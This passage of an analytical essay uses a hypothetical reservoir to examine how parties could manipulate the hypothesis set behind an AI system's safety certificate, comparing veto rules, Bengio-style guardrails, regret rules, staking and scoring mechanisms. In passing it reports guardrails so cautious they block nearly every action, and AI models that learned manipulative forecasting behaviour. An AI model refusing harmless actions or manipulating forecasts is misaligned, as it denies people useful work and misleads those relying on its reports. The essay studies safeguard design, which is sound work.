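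A detailed submodel is easier to check than a single number. A submodel that predicts daily inflow makes 365 predictions a year, so reviewers would soon notice errors about ordinary flows. But accuracy on ordinary days is weak evidence of accuracy about extremes, because curves that agree on ordinary floods can give very different values of q.

After deployment, the parties can compare events with the certificate's predictions. Suppose the planner certified high water using the company's figure of 2%, so the certificate predicts floods in 1% of years, but the true rate is 2%. If the parties watch only for floods, they need about 590 years to reach ten-to-one odds against the certificate, and the town floods about 12 times in that period. Watching for extreme inflows takes half as long.

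They could act on weaker evidence, for example by withdrawing the certificate if two extreme inflows occur in its first 25 years. That rule has a 26% chance of catching the false 2% estimate, and a 9% chance of withdrawing the certificate if 2% was correct. Monitoring is much more useful for things that happen often. If a gate jams under the pressure of high water, the operators will probably find out in the first season, long before an extreme inflow arrives.

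### AI forecasters as a reference

Comparative tests work best with a well-informed rival who has no stake in the answer, and many reservoirs won't have one. An AI forecaster might fill the role. From January to April 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. On a scale where zero is a tie, the bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the next round, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

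The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar finding for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they could see, and that none demonstrably beat it.

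An AI reference that sees the company's 2% before making its own estimate might likewise stay close to 2%, so the parties should get its estimate before showing it any submissions, much as Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

These contests are also weak evidence about extreme floods. Their questions resolve within months, and recent news often helps to answer them, but nobody has a long track record of predicting events that happen once in 25 years. An AI could still estimate q with little effort from public rainfall data and neighbouring rivers, and reviewers could ask the company to explain a large difference between that estimate and its own. If the AI has to use the company's gauge readings, its estimate is not fully independent of the company.

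AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the standard formula, N forecasters whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones, so three with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to only about 1.2. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

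These correlations probably exaggerate the problem. If two perfect forecasters both gave an event a 50% chance, their errors would be identical whatever happened, because nobody could have known the outcome. Both studies also used older models. In Metaculus's spring comparison, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, so combining different bots seems to have cancelled some errors. But adding many weaker bots made the results worse, and in the summer round a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

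Human experts may be a more independent check. Spiro found no sign that Metaculus's human forecasters had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT launched, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated.

Suppose the company, the town and the agency all ask the same AI how to extend the inflow curve to extreme floods, and it recommends the exponential curve every time. They all submit a q of 1%, which matches the AI reference, so a comparison across contributors finds no discrepancy even though the true figure is 4%. Nobody has lied or selected anything. A company that knew the AI would recommend this curve could get high water certified just by suggesting that everyone defer to the AI on that part of the model.

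## Does adding a pessimistic hypothesis work as a veto?

If a certificate has to cover every hypothesis in a set, and nobody controls what goes into the set, then one pessimistic hypothesis can block every policy. The proof is short. Write r(π, h) for the yearly flood risk of policy π under hypothesis h. With a hypothesis set H, the worst-case rule judges π by

R_H(π) = the largest r(π, h) for any h in H.

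If somebody adds a hypothesis g, the new worst case is the larger of R_H(π) and r(π, g), so adding a hypothesis can make a policy look worse but never better. Removing one has the opposite effect. A party that wants caution therefore gains by adding hypotheses, while a party that wants a bolder policy has to get them removed.

| Values of q in the set | Worst case, high water | Worst case, medium water | Worst case, low water | Certified policy |
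|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | High |
| 2%, 4% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | Medium |
| 2%, 4%, 10% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% | Low |
| 2%, 4%, 10%, 25% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 1.25% | None |

Once the town has added 10%, the power company has to persuade the others to remove it. That is harder than adding it, because the town only had to argue that 10% is possible, while the company has to argue that it isn't.

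The mixtures in a credal set don't change these worst cases for probabilities and expected values, but they can lack other properties that a certificate might require. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, give the example of two forecasters who disagree about rain and about a biased coin but agree that the two are independent. The average of their forecasts gives rain and heads together a probability of 20.5%, but independence would require 19%. So a requirement that inflows and gate failures be independent could hold under each hypothesis and fail under a mixture.

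### Vetoes and steering

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when no policy passes. Suppose people would keep working the gates as they do now, with a routine that floods the town in 30% of extreme inflows and earns the company £8 million a year. *Certified Decisions* (2025) notes that a decision maker who cares only about the worst case, and faces enough ambiguity, always falls back on the safe action. At the reservoir, the fallback is the present routine, which is not especially safe. With the honest q of 4%, its flood risk is 1.2% a year, compared with 0.8% for medium water.

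A blanket veto would therefore hurt the town and help the company, which earns £1 million a year more from the present routine than from medium water. The company gains even more by blocking low water. If the town adds 10% to get low water certified, the company can add 25% so that nothing passes, and it then earns £8 million a year instead of £4 million. It can do this without believing in the 25% river or wanting caution.

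The town's 10% is a case of steering, because it rules out high and medium water but leaves low water available. A contributor can steer more precisely with a hypothesis about a single policy. For example, the town could leave q at 4% and suggest that the gates work badly at medium water, so that an extreme inflow floods the town with a probability of 0.3. The risk from medium water is then 1.2%, which rules it out, so low water again ranks first even though no policy's worst case has improved. A steering hypothesis is harder to recognise than a veto, since the project goes ahead and the contributor looks cooperative.

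### The case for letting one hypothesis block a policy

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a committee of wise people to explain the appeal of the worst-case rule. The members' theories all fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. Suppose nine of ten members put the risk of a policy at 0.4% and the tenth puts it at 5%. If the committee has a 1% limit and goes by the average, 0.86%, it will approve the policy, but if the tenth member is right, the real risk is five times the limit. The committee can be sure of staying within the limit only if it goes by the most worried member's estimate.

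The rule also protects people whom the others could outvote. In Dalrymple's scheme, the stakeholders approve a policy by something like a weighted majority vote, and the company, the farmers and the river agency might all benefit from water levels that endanger only the town. If the town can add a hypothesis to the set, the others have to deal with its evidence and can't just outvote it. Some of the alternatives would discard a lone warning even if it were true. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), for instance, describes decision makers who ignore the most pessimistic expert in case that expert is too pessimistic.

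Elkin and Wheeler argue for keeping every view when equally well-informed people disagree, because a set of probabilities preserves points of agreement that an average would lose. But they assume that the peers are also equally skilled, and they leave strategic motives aside. They also accept that if nine peers out of ten agree, perhaps the tenth should give way. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, prove that a fairly weak unanimity condition keeps a group's beliefs within the convex hull of its members' beliefs. The condition stops the group from adopting a hypothesis far from anything its members believe, but it doesn't oblige the group to keep every hypothesis that a member proposes.

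A veto gives up whatever the blocked policy would have achieved, which can include safety. Suppose the pessimist is right about the river and q is 25%. Low water would flood the town in 1.25% of years, slightly above the limit, so the planner rejects it. The present routine then continues and floods the town in 7.5% of years, six times as often as low water would have.

A good remedy would stop contributors from blocking policies for their own benefit without silencing people like the tenth committee member. None of the four remedies below does both very well.

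### Plausibility thresholds

The parties could drop hypotheses that fit the data badly. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) describes such a rule from the economists Epstein and Schneider. It eliminates every hypothesis whose likelihood, relative to that of the best-fitting one, doesn't exceed a fixed threshold. On the 50-year record with two extreme inflows, the 10% hypothesis has a relative likelihood of 0.28 and the 25% hypothesis 0.0003. With a threshold of 0.1, the 25% hypothesis drops out and the 10% hypothesis stays, so the planner certifies low water instead of certifying nothing.

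The threshold stops this veto but not the steering. Waiting for more data wouldn't help much either, because the town can rule out medium water by submitting any q above 5%. If the true value is 4%, reviewers would need about 1,700 years of records on average before a q of 5.1% fell below the threshold.

Bengio and colleagues give each theory, their word for a hypothesis, a prior probability and update it on the data by Bayes' rule. They then rank the theories from most to least probable, and admit a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. A safety system, or guardrail, rejects an action if the chance of harm is too high under any admitted theory.

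This works because the true theory's probability is unlikely ever to fall very low. Misleading data can lower it for a while, but Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times the theory's prior. If α is smaller than δ times that prior, then with the same probability the true theory always stays in the admitted set, and the highest risk in the set is at least as high as the true risk.

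Suppose each of the four values of q has a prior of 25%. After the 50-year record, q = 4% has a probability of 51%, q = 2% has 34%, q = 10% has 14% and q = 25% has about 0.01%. With α set at 1%, only q = 25% is excluded, and the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 95%. The parties could also exclude q = 10% by raising α to 15%, and medium water would then pass. But the guarantee would hold with a probability of less than 40%, so they would give up most of their protection to get the bolder policy.

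In experiments by Bengio and colleagues, an AI agent repeatedly chose between ten actions and "died" if its reward went above a certain level. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, even though nobody in the experiments was trying to block anything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

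Cohen and Hutter had already shown how to construct such a theory in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their pessimistic agent collects its most probable world models until their combined probability reaches β, then picks the policy with the best worst case across those models. At the reservoir, the agent would take the 10% river into account with β at 95%, but not at 80%. The agent lets a human mentor act if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy might turn out to be worthless. Some limit on pessimism seems necessary in practice. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which agents that always prepared for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

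Cohen and Hutter's safety proof uses a pessimistic model that agrees with the true one until some event first happens, and predicts zero reward from then on. Before the event, both models make the same predictions, so no data can favour one over the other. As long as the pessimistic model is in the set, the agent won't cause the event, although the mentor still might. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the pessimistic model's prior weight. With β at 99.9% and w at 2%, this limit is 5%. Cohen and Hutter want this caution because the event could be a catastrophe that nobody thought to describe. In a jointly authored model, however, a contributor could use the same construction to block anything new.

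The town could do this by replacing "q is 25%" with "q was 4% until now and will be 25% from this year on". The new hypothesis fits the record exactly as well as 4% does, so it passes any test of likelihood. About 14 years of new data would give ten-to-one odds against it, but by then the town could have moved the date to a later year. A hydrologist who has noticed a melting glacier upstream might submit the same hypothesis sincerely. Since the past data can't distinguish the two cases, the parties have to decide how much prior weight a sudden change deserves.

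The company can therefore target the prior weights instead. Suppose it persuades the others to give the 10% hypothesis a prior of only 1% and to split the rest between the 2% and 4% hypotheses. After the 50-year record, the 10% hypothesis has a probability of about 0.3%. With α at 1%, the planner drops it and certifies medium water. The guarantee then doesn't cover the case where the 10% hypothesis is true.

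Duplicates can also change which theories stay in the set, because Bengio and colleagues' rule compares each theory's probability with the total probability of the theories above it. If every submission gets the same prior, the company can push the 10% hypothesis out by submitting 41 copies of its 2% hypothesis. Giving each contributor a fixed amount of prior probability to divide among its submissions would prevent this, but it would penalise a careful pessimist. If the town divided its share among a hundred slightly different versions of a severe river, each might be too improbable to stay in the set.

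Exact copies don't affect a simple likelihood threshold, but the company can exploit it in another way. Suppose both extreme inflows came in the first 25 years. The company adds a hypothesis in which q was 8% until year 25, when a forest grew upstream, and has been 1% since then. This fits the record 3.2 times as well as a constant 4%, so the relative likelihood of 10% falls from 0.28 to 0.087. A threshold of 0.1 now excludes the 10% hypothesis, and medium water passes. With a threshold, then, an optimist can gain by adding a hypothesis if it fits well enough to exclude a pessimistic one.

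### Comparison with the status quo

Alternatively, the AI system could be allowed to run any policy that is no riskier than the present routine under every hypothesis. The yearly risk is 0.3 × q for the present routine, 0.2 × q for medium water and 0.5 × q for high water. Medium water is therefore safer than the present routine whatever q is, and high water is always riskier. Low water also passes, but it earns less, so the planner certifies medium. Neither the company's 2% nor the town's 25% can then change the policy.

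*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) develops a similar method for planning with an inaccurate model. The method improves on an existing policy where the model is accurate and falls back on that policy elsewhere. Finding the best such policy is computationally hard in general, so the paper uses an approximation, which did significantly better than standard methods in several tests.

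The two policies should be compared under the same hypothesis. Suppose the old policy has a 3% risk under one hypothesis and a 0.5% risk under another, while the new policy has a 0.5% risk under the first and a 2.5% risk under the second. The new policy has the lower worst-case risk, but switching to it multiplies the risk by five if the second hypothesis is true.

Anyone who wants to block medium water now has to argue against the policy itself. The company might suggest that an AI system would misjudge how fast to open the gates, giving medium water a flood chance of 0.35. As with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic model, no past record contradicts this if no AI system has run the dam before. But the claim is about gates and software, so engineers can partly check it in a simulator or with a supervised trial on ordinary flows, without waiting decades for extreme inflows.

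The parties also gain a reason to distort the figure for the present routine. If the town gets the others to accept 0.15 instead of 0.3, medium water fails and the planner certifies low. If the company gets them to accept 0.5, high water passes. The operators' records contain only two extreme inflows, too few to determine the correct figure. Forest carbon baselines have a similar weakness, but here the parties can at least study how the operators work.

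The result is mixed for a sincere pessimist. If q really is 10%, the rule lowers the town's yearly risk from 3% to 2%, whereas a veto would leave it at 3%. But 2% is still twice the original limit, and the pessimist's evidence about the river no longer affects the choice. The parties could keep a separate procedure for such warnings, perhaps one that also applies to the human operators, since if the river is that dangerous, the present routine needs changing whether or not an AI system takes over.

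The comparison suits the Open Agency Architecture quite well, because davidad asked for a system whose catastrophic risks would be no worse than the status quo. If the status quo is dangerous, blocking every policy isn't a cautious choice. But the parties would have to agree on how dangerous the world would be without the system, and an AI company keen to deploy one would have a strong incentive to exaggerate that danger.

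### Weighted regret

The worst-case rule gives optimistic hypotheses no influence, because they never produce the worst case. A rule based on regret does give them influence. A policy's regret under a hypothesis is how far its value falls short of the best available policy's value under that hypothesis. Halpern and Leung multiply each regret by a weight for the hypothesis, then choose the policy whose largest weighted regret is smallest. After new data arrive, they multiply each weight by the likelihood of the data under that hypothesis, then rescale the weights so that the largest is 1.

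For the reservoir, a policy's value is the company's yearly earnings minus the average flood damage, with a flood costing £500 million. If q is 10%, medium water earns £7 million and causes £10 million of damage on average, so its value is −£3 million. Low water has a value of £1.5 million, so the regret of choosing medium is £4.5 million. If the three hypotheses start with equal weights, the 50-year record gives the following figures.

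| Regret (£ million a year) | q = 2%, weight 0.67 | q = 4%, weight 1 | q = 10%, weight 0.28 | Largest weighted regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High water | 0 | 3 | 16.5 | 4.7 |
| Medium water | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Low water | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Low water wins narrowly, and medium water would overtake it after three more years without an extreme inflow. Adding the 25% hypothesis makes no difference, because its weight is 0.0003. A sincere pessimist does fairly well under this rule. The 10% hypothesis has less influence than under the worst-case rule, but it never drops out at a sharp cut-off, and it regains weight with each extreme inflow. The rule isn't vulnerable to exact duplicates either, because Halpern and Leung give identical hypotheses the highest of their weights, not the sum. But a hypothesis about something that has never happened keeps its full weight relative to the truth.

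Contributors could also manipulate the list of policies. Suppose the company proposes keeping the reservoir completely full, which would earn £14 million a year but flood the town in 80% of extreme inflows. The rule would never choose this policy. But if q is 2%, it is the best policy on the list, so adding it raises low water's largest weighted regret to 1.7. Medium water's stays at 1.3, so the rule now chooses medium water. Halpern and Leung point out the same weakness with a delivery robot that may have broken some cupcakes. Checking the cupcakes minimises regret until somebody adds a reckless option. Carrying on without checking then ranks higher, even though the robot wouldn't take the new option.

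Other rules let optimists influence the result more directly. One family that Pivato and Tchouante discuss, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, averages the best and worst cases. With equal weights and the set of 2%, 4% and 10%, medium water scores 1.2% and fails. If the company adds a hypothesis in which extreme inflows never happen, the score falls to exactly 1% and medium passes. This rule removes the pessimists' advantage, but it encourages both sides to submit extremes. *Certified Decisions* instead considers a weighted average of the worst case and the expected result under a prior. A very pessimistic hypothesis can still dominate that average, because its worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

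All of these rules give up something that a certificate provides. The policy with the least regret may break the 1% limit under a hypothesis that most of the parties find quite plausible, as medium water does at 10%. The parties could use regret only to choose among policies that already meet the limit, but a pessimistic hypothesis could then rule policies out before regret is considered.

### A price on blocking

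If the parties can't tell sincere objections from strategic ones, they could require objectors to stake something. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a scheme in which people stake a special currency for or against letting an AI agent run for a set period. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its stakes, which favours many small contributors over one large one. In the paper's example, five supporters stake 4 each and a single objector stakes 36. The supporters score (5 × 2)² = 100 and the objector scores 36, so the agent may run even though the objector staked more than the supporters combined. To start, the agent also needs a minimum level of support, a set margin over the opposition, and a certificate that it is within a safety limit.

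The scheme concerns people's preferences about an agent, not hypotheses about the world, but the reservoir's parties could adapt it by asking for a money stake behind any hypothesis that would block a policy. A hundred residents who staked £1 each would have a combined score of 10,000, and the company would need to stake £10,000 on its own to match them.

Under these rules, objectors lose their stakes only if the agent goes ahead. If they stop it, they get their stakes back with a bonus, which is larger for those who committed early. The price therefore mainly discourages people who expect to lose. A company that would gain £1 million a year from a successful block would hardly worry about risking £10,000. The formula also depends on checking that every contributor is a distinct person, since a company that could pose as a hundred residents would get a hundred residents' influence.

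The town would probably do well under such a scheme, because many people there share the same danger. A lone hydrologist with a true warning would do badly and lose the stake. Chandra and colleagues would compensate some overruled objectors from a bond posted by the agent's operator, but only those harmed by the agent, and only if the harm is proven. A hydrologist who lives safely on a hill would get nothing. The parties could instead reward contributors whose hypotheses turn out to be accurate, but they would need a scoring rule and enough outcomes to score.

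Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their scheme, because they think a certified safety limit should overrule any market in such cases. At the reservoir, that limit would come from the certificate, which depends on the hypothesis set. So for the most serious harms, the parties would still have to decide which hypotheses to admit.

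## Can payments make honest contribution the best strategy?

The parties could pay for accuracy as well as check contributions, so that an honest figure earns a contributor more than a convenient one. This works well for forecasters who don't care what the planner decides. The power company does care, so the payment needed to keep it honest depends on how much it could gain from a distorted figure and how rarely events would contradict that figure.

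### Paying a forecaster who has no stake

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected payment by reporting what they believe. If the rule is strictly proper, any other report lowers their expected payment. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) write it as −(f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

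Suppose a hydrologist with no interest in the water level believes that the yearly chance of an extreme inflow is q, but reports r. The expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it falls to zero when r equals q. A hydrologist who believes 4% but reports 2% loses an extra 0.0004. If the parties multiply the score by £1 million, the lie costs the hydrologist £400 a year on average, which is enough to deter it when the hydrologist has nothing to gain from lying.

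The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The expected penalty for a false report is D, the same quantity that determines how fast data count against a false q. If the forecaster reports 2% when the truth is 4%, the penalty is 0.0079.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that proper scoring rules all reward honesty but don't all reward effort equally. If an expert can flip a coin as often as they like before forecasting its behaviour, and each flip takes some effort, the best number of flips for the expert depends on the rule. A hydrologist could likewise give an honest estimate based on little work, so the parties should choose a rule that makes a careful study worthwhile for the hydrologist.

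### The power company's stake

The power company earns £3 million more a year if it reports 2% instead of 4%. To cancel this gain, the parties would have to multiply the quadratic score by £7.5 billion (£3 million divided by 0.0004). With the logarithmic rule, the multiplier would be about £380 million.

These two figures differ mostly because of their units. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) uses a form of the quadratic rule with a term for each outcome. That doubles the penalty and halves the multiplier to £3.75 billion, but leaves the payments unchanged. The actual payments are easier to compare. The parties can add any amount that depends only on the outcome without affecting anyone's incentives, and they can set these amounts so that the payment for a report of 4% is always zero. A company that reports 2% then collects money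 in ordinary years and pays it out in years with an extreme inflow.

| Rule | Multiplier | Company collects in an ordinary year | Company pays in an extreme year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | £7.5 billion | £9 million | £291 million |
| Logarithmic | £380 million | £8 million | £262 million |
| Single bet at 2% | £150 million | £3 million | £147 million |

Under the single bet, only those who report 2% or less have to accept a wager at 49 to 1 that no extreme inflow will come. This rule is also proper, though crude. No proper rule can deter the lie with a payment below £147 million, because a company that sincerely believes 2% must not expect to lose by reporting it.

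The payments are so large because extreme inflows are rare. The company profits from high water every year but has to pay only once in 25 years on average, so one payment has to outweigh decades of profit. A company that earns £10 million a year may be unable to pay £291 million. If bankruptcy limits its loss to £100 million, the quadratic rule makes lying more profitable than it was without payments, because the company can expect to collect about £8.6 million a year from ordinary years and lose only £4 million a year from extreme ones. There is also a 36% chance that no extreme inflow comes for 25 years, by which time the managers who chose the figure may have retired.

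The payments needed to deter misreporting also grow quickly as the honest value approaches a threshold. If the honest value is 2.1% and the company reports 2%, it still gains £3 million a year, but the quadratic penalty is only one in a million, so the multiplier has to be £3 trillion. The logarithmic rule requires about £120 billion and the single bet £3 billion. The town could get low water certified by reporting slightly more than 5% instead of 4%, and deterring that would take a quadratic multiplier of about £30 billion.

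### Removing the stake

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011; final version 2012) describes a cheaper approach. In its example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely, and the town's weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the mayor pays only for accuracy, she has to pay enough to outweigh the forecaster's interest in the rental. She could instead reduce the payment by whatever the forecaster gains from her decision.

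Boutilier calls this a compensation rule. The expert receives

C(r, x) = S(r, x) − B(π(r), x),

where S is any proper score, x is the outcome, π(r) is the decision that follows from the report r, and B is the expert's own benefit from that decision. When the expert adds B back in, only the proper score remains, so honesty is the best strategy. Boutilier proves that every rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form.

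For the reservoir, the parties could charge the company £3 million a year when the planner certifies high water and pay it £3 million a year when the planner certifies low water. The company then earns £7 million under every policy. A quadratic score with a multiplier of £1 million is now enough to make lying unprofitable, even though lying costs the company only £400 a year. Regulators use a related idea when they offer network companies menus of contracts.

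The charge works if the company has to take part, for instance as a condition of its licence. If it can refuse, it may prefer to stay silent and hope for high water. Boutilier shows that if an expert might expect any decision by default, it will take part only if a payment makes up for not getting its favourite one. The company would need £3 million a year for medium water and £6 million for low water, so the town and the farmers would be paying it not to endanger the town. Boutilier recommends choosing experts whose interests are small or match the decision maker's, or who can't refuse. The river agency fits that description better than the company, but the company owns the gauges.

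The parties also need to know what the company gains from each decision, and the company has a reason to understate its profit from high water. Public electricity prices would allow a rough estimate, and Boutilier shows that rough estimates still help. If the parties can place each of the company's earnings figures within a range £200,000 wide, and always use the midpoint, the company can gain at most £200,000 a year by lying. The quadratic multiplier needed to deter a report of 2% instead of 4% then falls from £7.5 billion to £500 million, and the payment in an extreme year falls from £291 million to about £19 million.

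A lie matters only if it changes the planner's decision, so Boutilier suggests making the score steepest near the decision thresholds, as the single bet does. He also considers a planner that chooses partly at random, with probabilities that shift gradually as the report changes. A small lie then brings only a small gain, which the penalty from a suitable score can outweigh. But this planner sometimes has to choose a policy it considers inferior.

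Compensation becomes expensive when several contributors have interests of their own. In an ordinary prediction market, each forecaster in effect pays the previous one, and the organiser pays only for the final forecast. Boutilier finds that with self-interested experts, the organiser generally has to pay a subsidy that grows in proportion to the number of experts. Parties who can't afford that would need a way to combine contributions without payments.

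### Forecasts about policies nobody chooses

Boutilier assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event the expert is predicting. This is true of extreme inflows, which don't depend on the water level, but not of floods in the town. Suppose the planner asks for a single forecast of this year's flood risk, and certifies high water if the forecast is 1% or less and medium water otherwise. If the honest q is 4%, a forecast of 1% or less leads to a real risk of 2%, while any higher forecast leads to a real risk of 0.8%. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong. Boeken and colleagues give a similar example, in which a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases prompts a government to prevent them.

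Forecasters can avoid this by giving a separate forecast for each water level. But the parties will observe the result for only one level, so they can't check the forecasts for the others, which *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) calls counterfactuals. This gives even a neutral forecaster a reason to steer the decision. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster of an event with probability p expects to lose p(1 − p), which is 0.0079 for floods at medium water and 0.0020 at low water. A forecaster can therefore expect a better score by exaggerating the flood risk at medium water, so that the planner certifies low water and never tests the exaggeration. If the parties had set the multiplier at £7.5 billion to counter the company's interest in high water, they would have given every forecaster an interest in low water worth about £45 million a year. Payments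 for accuracy also do little to discourage a strategic veto, because the planner never tries a policy that looks too dangerous.

Forecasters can also steer a decision towards a policy to profit from correcting an error about it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a firm will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the higher chance of being profitable according to a prediction market. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert reports honestly, the firm invests in wind and the expert earns nothing for correcting the solar estimate. If the expert falsely reports that wind has no chance, the firm invests in solar and the expert expects to profit from correcting the solar estimate.

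Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, proved that a strictly proper rule exists if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues showed that this condition is also necessary for the full incentive for honesty. The rule divides the payment for each forecast by the chance that the decision maker chooses the action it describes. For example, if the planner picks high water 1% of the time, it multiplies the score for the high-water forecast by 100 when it does. The expected payment then doesn't depend on which policy the planner favours.

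If a planner chose high and low water 1% of the time each and medium water otherwise, the average yearly flood risk would rise only from 0.8% to about 0.81%. But the parties would learn very little, because they would see a flood at high water about once in 5,000 years. The payments would also be a hundred times as large. Random choice alone is also not enough when several experts contribute. Chen and Kash describe a randomised market in which the forecasts are already correct, at 80% and 70%, but the next expert profits by changing both to 75%. Some policies are too dangerous to try even once in a million years, so the method can't be used for the catastrophic risks that Dalrymple had in mind.

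### Shares and competing forecasters

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, the decision maker doesn't have to act at random. An expert recommends an action and predicts its result, and the decision maker always follows the recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper rule then amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project, which pay more the better it turns out. If each share costs more than the last, the number the expert buys shows how well they expect the project to go. The decision maker can't strictly reward the expert for anything else, such as predicting the exact chance of one outcome, because the expert would then recommend whatever action was easiest to predict.

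Oesterheld and Conitzer also conclude that experts must not profit when the project fails. A building firm that repairs flood damage would therefore be a poor choice to supply the flood submodel. The power company poses a different problem because it already has a large private stake in high water. Shares in the town's welfare could offset that stake, but only if the parties agreed on how to value a flood. Hudson (*Joint Scoring Rules*, 2024) objects that decision makers often can't specify what they value precisely enough for such payments.

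Hudson instead makes two or more forecasters compete. Each receives an ordinary proper score minus the average of the others' scores, so the payments add up to zero. If the planner chooses a more predictable policy, everyone's ordinary score rises by the same amount and nobody gains. The planner relies on the most favourable forecast for each action, so if one forecaster exaggerates the flood risk at medium water, an honest rival can still get medium water certified, and the exaggerator loses money. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the planner takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, without having to randomise. In a toy environment, training AI models on zero-sum scores made them more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned.

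The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and cares only about the score. This could roughly describe the AI modellers in Dalrymple's scheme, but it doesn't describe the power company. If the company forecasts 2% and the river agency 4%, a planner that relies on the most favourable forecast certifies high water. The company loses the same expected amount as before, so the multiplier still has to be £7.5 billion. But competition settles who receives the money, since the company pays the agency.

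Boeken and colleagues later studied the problem without assuming how forecasts affect outcomes. They prove that in general no classical scoring rule elicits correct forecasts in such settings, even when forecasters make a separate forecast for each action. One remedy they offer is to pay forecasters according to how well the decision turns out, plus a suitably scaled score for accuracy. The other bases payments on an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the distribution of outcomes that follows it. Both still depend on observed outcomes, so the rarity of extreme inflows remains a problem.

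### Claims that no outcome will settle

Peer prediction pays contributors for claims about policies that nobody tries, such as how the gates would behave at high water, by comparing their reports with one another. Suppose the gates are equally likely to be sound or weak, and two engineers inspect them separately, each reaching the right conclusion 80% of the time. An engineer who finds the gates weak should expect a 68% chance that the other will report the same. The mechanism calculates this probability from the first engineer's report and scores it against the second's.

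If the second engineer is honest, the first expects a quadratic loss of 0.22 from an honest report and 0.35 from a lie. The first engineer's best response is therefore to be honest too, even though nobody ever checks the gates. The payments also reward a more careful inspection, because a better-informed agent expects a higher score for predicting the same thing, as *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) proves.

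However, the engineers can do better by colluding. If both always report that the gates are sound, each loses only 0.10, less than half the loss from honesty, and neither has to visit the dam. Mechanisms that cover many dams can reward only agreement beyond what would occur by chance, so that giving the same answer every time earns nothing. But a company and its consultancy could still decide together, dam by dam, which answer suits them, and they would agree far more often than by chance. Even without collusion, the payment has to exceed what the false report is worth to the company.

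Kirthevasan Kandasamy and colleagues have designed newer mechanisms for parties who share data. In one from 2023, several parties collect costly measurements of the same unknown average. If everyone simply pooled their data, some would collect too little or invent readings. The mechanism therefore compares each party's data with everyone else's, and the more they differ, the more noise it adds to the copy of the others' data that the party receives. Honesty is each party's best strategy when the others are honest. When all of them are, the total of errors and collection costs is at most twice the lowest possible.

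This mechanism needs no payments, which would appeal to a town with a small budget, but the threat of receiving a noisy copy works only on a party that needs the others' data. The power company already knows its river and wants high water, so it would hardly mind getting a noisy copy of the town's rainfall records. Both kinds of mechanism also guarantee only that no party gains by lying alone. Here, if the company and a consultancy submit matching false readings, the town's honest data look like the outliers and the town gets the noisy copy.

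### A general limit, and payments after the event

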